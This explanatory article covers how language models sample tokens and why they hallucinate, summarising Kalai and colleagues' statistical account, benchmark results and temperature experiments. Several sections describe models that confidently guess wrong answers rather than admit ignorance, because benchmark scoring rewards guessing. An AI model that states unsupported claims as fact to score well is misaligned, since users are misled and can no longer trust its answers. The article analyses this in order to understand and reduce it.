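# Random sampling and unreliable language-model output: drift, contradiction, hallucination, and what external checks can fix

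## How a language model picks its words

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these networks. To write a reply, a program normally picks one piece at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. The reply is usually fluent and often correct, but sometimes it is false, contradicts itself, or departs from the tone or rules that someone set for it. The random picks are an obvious possible cause of these faults, but whether they are the actual cause depends on the details of the procedure.

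### Tokens, context and the chain rule

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. In English most tokens are whole words, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a twelve-word German title by Einstein that splits into 27 tokens. A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The context is everything the network takes in before the next word is picked: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far, any attached documents, and the part of the reply already written. A conversation changes only the context, not the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

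Given the words "So long and thanks for", the toy model in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. Once "all" is in place the network computes fresh probabilities, and "the" now gets 0.77. The probability of the two-token continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length, and its general form is the chain rule:

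$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. The model generates text autoregressively, meaning that it produces one token at a time, each conditioned on the prompt and all the tokens before it.

The chain rule is exact, so any probability distribution over whole texts can be written word by word, including one that puts all its weight on true statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) conclude that, leaving computation aside, the word-by-word format has no more statistical significance than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. The format alone therefore does not explain falsehoods, which may come from bad learned probabilities or from bad picks.

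Language models generate text one token at a time for a practical reason, which is that no program could score every possible text separately. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of just twenty tokens.

### From scores to a draw

The network's raw output is a list of scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher logit means a more likely token. To compute the logits, the network condenses the whole context into one long list of numbers and compares it with a stored list for each token. The more closely the two lists align, the higher the token's logit.

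A function named softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that everything is positive and adds up to 1. Temperature, written $T$, enters just before that, as a number that divides every logit:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the only candidate tokens are "Canberra", with a logit of 2, "Sydney", with 1, and "Melbourne", with 0. At temperature 1, raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits before the softmax, which widens the gaps between the probabilities, while a temperature of 2 halves the logits and narrows the gaps.

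To draw a token, the program lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. The last column of the table shows the result when the number is 0.85.

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Token drawn at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Canberra |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | Sydney |
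| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | Melbourne |

Some rows add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. Every row uses the same logits and the same random number, but the output varies among three cities, one of which is correct.

Temperature never changes how the tokens rank, though. "Canberra" is the most likely token in every row. It is 7.4 times as likely as "Sydney" at temperature 0.5, 2.7 times at 1 and 1.6 times at 2. Lowering the temperature helps in this example because the true answer happens to have the highest logit. If "Sydney" had the logit of 2 and "Canberra" the logit of 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the chance of the false answer from 0.67 to 0.87.

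All the deliberate randomness is in the draw. Given the same weights, context and arithmetic, the network always produces the same logits. Hydari and Iqbal point out that even the draw is repeatable in principle, because the random numbers come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.

### Greedy decoding, top-k and top-p

A program can also skip the draw and always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In practice, this is what temperature 0 means. The formula would require dividing by zero, so software treats that setting as a special case. In theory greedy decoding returns the same text on every run, but commercial servers can give different answers even at temperature 0.

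The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* reports that people seldom use greedy decoding with large models because the text it produces tends to be generic and repetitive. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable text overall. Suppose it picks a token with probability 0.44 over one with probability 0.33. If the first token's best continuation has probability 0.5, that pair has a probability of 0.22. If the second token has a continuation with probability 1, that pair has a probability of 0.33, but greedy decoding never reaches it.

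Drawing from the full vocabulary produces strange words fairly often, because thousands of odd tokens each have a tiny probability but a significant combined one. Two truncation rules reduce this problem by removing the least probable tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p (nucleus sampling) keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) credits top-k to Fan and colleagues (2018) and top-p to Holtzman and colleagues (2020).

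When the distribution is flatter, top-p can keep more words, while top-k keeps the same number. In the Australian example, top-k with *k* = 2 drops "Melbourne" at every temperature. Top-p with *p* = 0.9 drops "Melbourne" at temperature 1, because the other two cities' probabilities add up to 0.91, but keeps it at temperature 2, where they add up to only 0.81.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for *p*, but practice varies more widely. *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, lists the settings it used for eight models, most of them now at least a generation old. Temperatures ranged from 0.6 to 1, five models had no effective top-p cut, and only one used top-k.

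Truncation removes only improbable tokens, so a false token can remain if it is probable enough. At temperature 1, "Sydney" survives both cuts, and rescaling raises its probability from 0.24 to 0.27.

### Where the probabilities come from

Pretraining supplies most of what a model contains. The network processes billions or trillions of tokens of text, largely from the web, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The ability to answer questions is largely a side effect of this training, because answers tend to follow questions in ordinary text. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the likely next token is "Charles", and after that "Darwin".

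Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. They then show it pairs of responses in which people, or another model, have marked one as better, and shift probability towards that one. Finally, they reward it for correct results on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems. The response marked as better in the second stage need not be true. In one example adapted from a published preference set, the question is whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the reply preferred over "Yes" includes the claim that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies.

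Many current models also "think" before they answer by generating working text that is often long and often hidden from the user. Hydari and Iqbal stress that this text consists of ordinary tokens from the same loop. When the working differs between two runs, the random draw of tokens can be enough to explain the difference. We need not assume that the network picks at random among hidden lines of reasoning.

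### A drawn token stays in the text

After each pick, the program appends the token to the context, and every later probability depends on it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes this step as irrevocable. That is true of the sampling loop, which scores, picks and appends tokens but never removes them. If the program picks "Sydney", the network next has to continue the text "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

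The model can still correct a mistake in the text that follows, for example by writing "no, sorry, Canberra". The mistake stays on the page, but the answer as a whole recovers. Such corrections are common in "thinking" text. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analysed 6,000 reasoning traces that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produced on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. It tracked backtracks, the places where the model retracts a conclusion, redoes a derivation or abandons an approach. In some traces the model fixed a local slip and moved on, while in others it kept revising long after useful progress had slowed. An early slip that is never corrected may also spread through the later reasoning, a weakness that *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) attributes to forward-only generation. The further claim that errors multiply with length is disputed.

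A language model can be trained to delete tokens it has already written. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained small models of 100 and 300 million parameters to output editing actions: insert a token, move the cursor, delete, or stop. Part of the training text contained planted wrong tokens, each followed immediately by its deletion. The trained models deleted an accidental repetition with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87 and a correct token with a probability of only 0.01 to 0.04. They rarely deleted a wrong word that was plausible in context. This is roughly what one would expect, because deletions come from the same kind of learned probabilities as insertions.

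DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, instead drafts a whole block of tokens at once and refines it over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) explains that any token in the block can change on any pass, but once the block is finished, the model adds it to the prompt and starts a new one. The paper also notes that most frontier systems remain autoregressive.

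Later tokens can correct earlier text, but not an action that software has already carried out. Hydari and Iqbal describe a toy customer-service agent, a model whose output can trigger actions in other software. Its next token is "look up the order" with a probability of 0.64 and "escalate the case" with a probability of 0.20. If the model samples "escalate the case" and the surrounding software carries it out, an apology in the next sentence does not reverse the escalation.

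### Three failures, and what a wrapper is

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood, or a statement that the supplied sources do not support. A self-contradiction is two outputs, or two parts of one output, that cannot both be true. Drift is a gradual change in tone, character or adherence to instructions over a long text or conversation.

Suppose an operator sets up an assistant as a formal museum guide and limits it to two sentences per answer. If a visitor asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and the guide answers 1930, that is a hallucination, because the bridge opened in 1932. If the guide gives 1932 in one reply and 1930 in another, it has contradicted itself, and even a visitor who doesn't know the date can tell that something is wrong. If the replies have become chatty paragraphs full of exclamation marks by the fortieth question, the guide has drifted, even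 though every date is correct.

The failures can occur together or separately. A guide that always answers 1930 is consistent but wrong. Kalai and colleagues report a case that combines falsehood with contradiction. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

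A wrapper is software or a procedure around a model that changes its inputs or handles its outputs without changing its weights. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, worked with building-equipment data at Trane Technologies and found that a model interpreted abbreviations such as AHU (air handling unit) differently from one session to the next. One wrapper they tested simply adds a glossary to the prompt. A wrapper for the museum guide might count sentences and reject any reply with more than two, or put each question to the model five times and compare the answers. Counting sentences would catch some of the drift but not the wrong date. Comparing answers might expose a date that keeps changing, but it would miss a wrong date that stays the same.

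In the birthday case, the random draw determined which date appeared on each attempt. The draw had this much effect only because the model had not put nearly all its probability on one date. Even if it had, that date could have been wrong. We therefore need to ask separately which of these failures the random draw causes and which a wrapper can fix from outside, without changing the model's weights.

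## Why models state falsehoods: the statistical account

DeepSeek-V3 gave a birthday for Adam Kalai even though the prompt asked for one only if the model knew it. Random sampling does not explain why it gave a date instead of declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace such answers to two causes. After pretraining, the model assigns considerable probability to false statements that nothing in its data distinguishes from true ones. Later, the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The article appeared in *Nature* and revises the group's September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

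### Contradicting the prompt, contradicting the world, and miscounting

Researchers often divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Suppose the museum guide's context includes a leaflet that gives 1932 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. If the guide answers 1930, the hallucination is intrinsic. Without the leaflet, the same answer is an extrinsic hallucination. A wrapper can look for intrinsic hallucinations using text it already holds, but it needs an outside source to find extrinsic ones.

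The *Nature* article opens with an extrinsic case in which three chatbots were asked, in November 2025, what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or said it didn't know.

Kalai and colleagues tested an intrinsic case by asking how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. This counts as an intrinsic hallucination because the prompt contains the word, but it is probably more useful to think of it as an ordinary mistake. The model had the facts it needed, but it receives the word as tokens, for instance D, EEP, SEE and K, which make the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working, went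 through the word letter by letter and got the count right. Writing out the working can fix a miscount, but it can't supply a fact that was never in the training data, such as someone's birthday.

### The "is it valid?" problem

It is hard to prove that a trained model must make errors, because some models make none. A model never states a falsehood if it always outputs "I don't know", recites random documents from an error-free training set, or matches the true distribution of language perfectly. The first two kinds are useless as models of language, and the third would need an impractical amount of data. A theorem therefore has to be about models that fit their training distribution reasonably well but not exactly.

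Kalai and colleagues split a set of plausible texts into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. They write $p(x)$ for the probability of a text $x$ in the distribution that the training data comes from, and $\hat p(x)$ for the probability that the model produces $x$. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it produces a text in $E$. The paper assumes that the training distribution contains no errors. Real training data does contain errors, which should only raise the error rate.

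They then set up a second task, which they call "is it valid?" or IIV. Half the time the examiner presents a valid text from the training distribution, and half the time an error chosen uniformly from $E$. The job is to label each text as valid or not. Any language model can serve as the classifier: compute $\hat p(x)$, and accept the text if the result is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The share of texts that this classifier labels wrongly is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The theorem connects the two error rates:

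$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts the classifier accepts and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

The proof has two cases. In the first, the classifier accepts errors. Each error appears in the examination with probability $1/(2|E|)$, but the model produces each accepted error with probability above $1/|E|$, so accepted errors add at least twice as much to err as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. In the second, the classifier rejects valid texts. If those texts have total probability $q$ in the training distribution, they make up $q/2$ of the examination. By the definition of $\delta$, the model must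 give all rejected texts together, valid or not, a probability of at least $q-\delta$. Each rejected valid text has probability at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

This bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, and the only plausible texts are the 365 statements that name a date. One is valid and 364 are errors. Because the model has no information about the birthday, it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. As a result, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is exactly one half and $\delta$ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 0.9973.

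If "I don't know" is added to the valid texts and the model produces nothing else, its error rate is 0. The theorem still holds because $\delta$ is now 1. The model gives probability 1 to a text that has probability 0 in the training distribution, which in this example always states the date. The right-hand side is then negative, so the bound no longer constrains the error rate.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

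So a model can avoid errors if $\delta$ is large, and the argument depends on whether pretraining allows that. Kalai and colleagues treat $\delta$ as a weak measure of miscalibration. They compare it to a minimal check on a weather forecaster, which is that the average forecast probability of rain should match the fraction of days on which it rained. A forecaster can pass that test while knowing very little. Similarly, the model that gave every birthday a probability of 1/365 had a $\delta$ of 0.

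Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training distribution. Take all the texts above the threshold (call this set $T$), multiply their probabilities by a number $s$, and rescale everything to add up to 1. At $s=1$, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the loss is

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal L}{ds}\right|_{s=1}=\hat p(T)-p(T)$$

and the size of that slope is $\delta$. If the model gives $T$ too much probability, shrinking $s$ slightly lowers the loss, and if it gives $T$ too little, raising $s$ does. A model at a local minimum has no such improvement left, so its $\delta$ is close to 0, provided that the network is flexible enough to make this one crude adjustment. "Always abstain" is therefore not somewhere that pretraining is likely to end up, unless the training text abstains all the time as well.

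The preprint includes a comparison from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report that fits this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but the match was weaker after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem becomes more concrete for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, where no pattern lets a model work out one fact from the others. Birthdays are the standard example. Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate on such facts from the singleton rate, which is the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

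The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. Suppose the training text states a birthday ten times, eight times for Einstein and once each for two people known only from their obituaries. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%, and Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people who have not come up yet. The model can only guess about those people. The singletons are used to estimate how many facts the model never saw. They are not necessarily the facts it gets wrong, because it may well have memorised the two obituaries.

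With $\text{sr}$ for the singleton rate and $N$ for the number of training examples, the bound is

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $\min_c|E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. The bound holds with probability of at least 99%, whatever algorithm does the training. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and a $\delta$ of 0, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each, and the model must err on at least 19% of birthday questions. This is the calculation behind the article's rounder statement that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of them appear once. With only a million examples the third term grows to nearly 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

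The "20% of questions" figure assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. Users who mostly ask about obscure people would presumably see a higher error rate, and those who ask about Einstein a much lower one. Kalai and colleagues also prove a nearly matching upper bound: some efficient algorithm produces a calibrated model with an error rate barely above the singleton rate. The lower bound already assumes error-free training data and allows any number of "I don't know" examples in it, so cleaning the data and adding such examples would not eliminate these errors.

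Country capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is close to 0 and the bound is uninformative. Models rarely get them wrong. The probabilities for Canberra and Sydney in the earlier example were invented. An empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026), cited in the article, largely corroborates the relationship between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

Academic references fit this account less well. Authors publicise their work, so a typical title appears on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies. Few titles should therefore be singletons, and errors should be rare, yet invented references have been a notorious problem. This doesn't contradict a lower bound, which permits any amount of additional error, but it does mean missing facts are not the only cause. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably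 than a database would.

They class this, like letter counting, as a poor-model error. Their clearest case is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", it predicts the next word from "out of" both times, so it cannot prefer "her mind" in one and "his mind" in the other. Over the two sentences it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. The preprint also attributes errors to falsehoods copied from the training data, questions unlike anything in that data, and problems too hard to compute, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message.

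### Why "autocomplete" is not the explanation

One intuitive explanation for false statements is that models write one word at a time and can get stuck with an opening that has no true continuation. Once a model has written "Adam Kalai was born on", a date more or less has to follow, and if the model has no good date, it will produce a bad one.

Kalai and colleagues reject this as the basic cause. They argue that errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of language, although a particular architecture can add errors of its own. The derivation above used only $\hat p(x)$, the probability of a complete text, and did not depend on tokens, prefixes or word order. A program that picked whole documents at once from the same distribution would therefore state falsehoods at the same rate. The argument should also apply to DiffusionGemma, which drafts a block of tokens together.

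This is the main challenge to the view that random sampling causes hallucination. In the birthday example, greedy decoding would give the same date on every run instead of a range of dates, but that date would still have only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. No rule for picking among the dates can do better, because the probabilities contain no information about which date is true.

Sampling can still cause some errors, however. The theorem's error rate is the rate at which errors occur when a program draws from $\hat p$ without modifying it. In the Canberra example, where the true answer ranked first, greedy decoding would have avoided every error. It may be fair to attribute errors to sampling when the model ranks the true answer first but leaves substantial probability on alternatives, and not when the true answer has no lead. The theorem doesn't establish how common each kind of error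 is in practice, which is an empirical question.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

The argument so far covers only pretrained models, but assistants also go through post-training, which is meant to remove confident falsehoods. Common post-training methods do reduce them, and the second half of the argument is about why some remain.

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Guessing a random birthday gives a 1 in 365 chance of a point, compared with no chance for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still score "I don't know" below an answer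 that is fair but contains hallucinations.

Their best illustration compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions as written, then repeated them with the scoring rule attached, explaining that wrong answers carried no penalty and that the model should always make its best guess.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
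| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives wrong answers more than three times as often. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first comparison came from abstaining. A leaderboard that reported only accuracy would have ranked the less reliable model higher.

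Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers, which is an old idea, and stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adapt to it. They call this an open rubric. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9.

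Stating the rule changes behaviour. With a penalty of 1 that the prompt did not mention, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per SimpleQA question and Grok 4 averaged 0.02. When the prompt spelled out an equivalent rule, they averaged 0.18 and 0.22. This wrapper is just a sentence or two added to the prompt, and it was not nearly enough at higher stakes. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models tested (GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The article also tests a check that compares two answers from the same model.

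The evidence for the incentive account is weaker than the proof for pretraining. The scoring clearly rewards guessing, and developers clearly care about scores, but no experiment has trained the same model under two scoring rules and compared how much hallucination each produces. The negative scores also suggest that incentives are only part of the problem, since those models had been told the penalty for an error and still answered too often, presumably because they overestimated their chances of being right. Developers can evidently resist the pressure from scoring, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini.

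### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues state in their preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have had only pretraining, though people sometimes cite the theorem as proof that language models will always hallucinate. They point out that a system that never hallucinates would be easy to build. It would look up a fixed list of questions in a database, pass simple sums to a calculator, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk on the paper, co-author Santosh Vempala added that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

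A pretrained model that makes no errors on unlearnable facts must have a large $\delta$, which makes it badly calibrated in that sense, and the paper acknowledges that a good assistant should be badly calibrated in this way. A large $\delta$ means only that the model's text no longer has the statistics of its training text, for example because the model abstains where a web page would have named a date. Such a model could still be perfectly calibrated in the more familiar sense, in which statements made with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. Good calibration in the familiar sense does not rule out falsehoods, since a model that always answered wrongly and attached 0% confidence to every answer would have no calibration error.

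Other theorists have argued on different grounds that hallucination is inevitable. As Kalai and colleagues summarise them, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) formalise a trade-off in which, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or suffer "mode collapse", where it fails to produce the full range of valid text. Xu and colleagues (2024) also hold that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues cite their work when discussing errors on computationally hard problems.

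These results are compatible with the database-and-calculator system, which avoids falsehoods by leaving out nearly everything. A system can also avoid falsehoods on hard problems, because "I don't know" is a valid reply even when no feasible computation will recover the encrypted message. The proofs appear to show that a system must either produce some false output or lose some range. For a question-answering system, losing range means lower coverage, the share of questions it answers. How much coverage it must give up depends on how well it can separate the questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong, and none of these theorems establishes that for a particular model.

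Kalai and colleagues note that a model's ability to identify questions it can't answer reliably need not grow with size. A small model that has learned no Māori can safely decline every question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer each one. They also expect accuracy to stay below 100% however good models become, because some real questions have no available answer. A model can avoid hallucinating on those by declining them.

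### How often current models hallucinate

Any measurement has to count wrong answers and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026 by the independent model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, does this for factual questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all.

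Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. These figures imply that Gemini answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, while Claude answered about 22% incorrectly, which makes its hallucination rate close to 70%. Claude leads by nine points on accuracy, but Gemini leads by eight when the score also counts errors. Gemini's lead would be much larger with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer.

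Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current version of the benchmark, at 4%. But a low rate alone doesn't show that a model knows much. On the previous version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. By the definition of the rate, the model gave wrong answers to only about 1% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Net scores have risen a great deal since the benchmark came out in November 2025, when even the best models were only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 54 probably understates the progress.

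Hallucination rates have not fallen as accuracy has risen. The technology news site *The Decoder* reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by 7 points on the net score, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% and it answered more often when it was uncertain (*Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*). Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy on the older question set rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score didn't change. This is roughly what one would expect if the newer model were more willing to guess on questions where its chances were about even.

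Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the test. HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, uses three-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The models it tested are now a few generations old. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases, or about 30% with web search. Larger models generally did better. Longer reasoning helped less reliably, because models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers, with more claims that could be wrong.

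## What randomness adds: temperature, zero temperature and repeated runs

The number of errors that random sampling adds depends on where the true answer ranks among the model's candidates. Suppose every answer is a single token, so one draw decides the whole reply. On question A, the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.7 and a false answer 0.3. On question B, it gives the true answer 0.2 and two false answers 0.5 and 0.3.

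Setting the temperature to $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling. On question A the squares are 0.49 and 0.09, so the false answer's rescaled probability is 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. The table gives the chance of a wrong answer at four settings.

| Setting | Question A (truth at 0.7) | Question B (truth at 0.2) |
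|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 16% | 89% |
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 80% |
| Temperature 2 | 40% | 74% |

As in the Canberra example, lowering the temperature helps only when the correct answer is the most probable one. For B, greedy decoding always gives the same false answer, the one with probability 0.5.

### Confabulations and stable errors

A confabulation is a hallucination whose content changes arbitrarily from one run to the next. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three runs, all wrong. A stable error is a wrong answer that the model gives on nearly every run. If a model gave one false answer a probability of 97% at temperature 1 and the true answer the other 3%, raising the temperature to 2 would still leave the false answer at about 85%.

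Some errors fall in between, such as DeepSeek-V3's count of the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which varied between 2 and 3 but was never right.

Greedy decoding makes confabulations look like stable errors, because the answer no longer changes between runs. The user then has less reason to doubt it.

Over a large set of questions, accuracy under greedy decoding is the share of questions on which the true answer ranks first, while accuracy at temperature 1 is the average probability of the true answer. If the probabilities are well calibrated, greedy decoding should do at least as well as sampling. On questions with a 0.7 to 0.3 split, where the leading answer is true 70% of the time, greedy decoding gets 70% right and sampling gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. With a 0.95 to 0.05 split, the figures are 95% and 90.5%, so greedy decoding's advantage shrinks as the probabilities become more concentrated.

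Real answers usually take many tokens, so the size of the effect in practice is a matter for experiments.

### What the experiments found

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of temperature, using 172 billion tokens. Roig, who works at the AI vendor Kamiwaza, tested 35 models with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. Each model answered questions about documents in its context at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs per setting. The context held 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, though Roig tested only 11 models at the longest length.

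A program filled a database with made-up facts and then wrote the documents from templates. This let Roig score the answers automatically, and no model could have seen the documents in training. Some questions were about entities that weren't in any of the documents, or about details that a document left out. The fabrication rate is the error rate on those questions.

Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 (60%) of 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. One of the three higher temperatures gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 (53%) of the combinations. Roig concludes from the fabrication result that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

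The comparison is lopsided, however, because temperature 0 was compared with the best of three alternatives. If all four settings were equally good and equally noisy, temperature 0 would come first about a quarter of the time. It came first on fabrication in 47% of cases, so the result doesn't show that any particular higher temperature beats 0 on fabrication. On accuracy, 60% is probably stronger evidence for temperature 0 than it looks.

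Most of the effects of temperature were small. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, compared with 72 points between the best and worst models. Temperature mattered more on questions that required combining facts from several documents, where the gap reached almost 12 points for GLM 4.6 at 128,000 tokens. Fabrication rose sharply with context length. Even with the best model and temperature at each length, the rate was 1.2% at 32,000 tokens, 3.2% at 128,000 and just over 10% at 200,000.

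In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) found that temperature had a much larger effect. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult. For each model and question set, they picked 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2, in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell as temperature rose for every model on every set, and the smaller models sometimes lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

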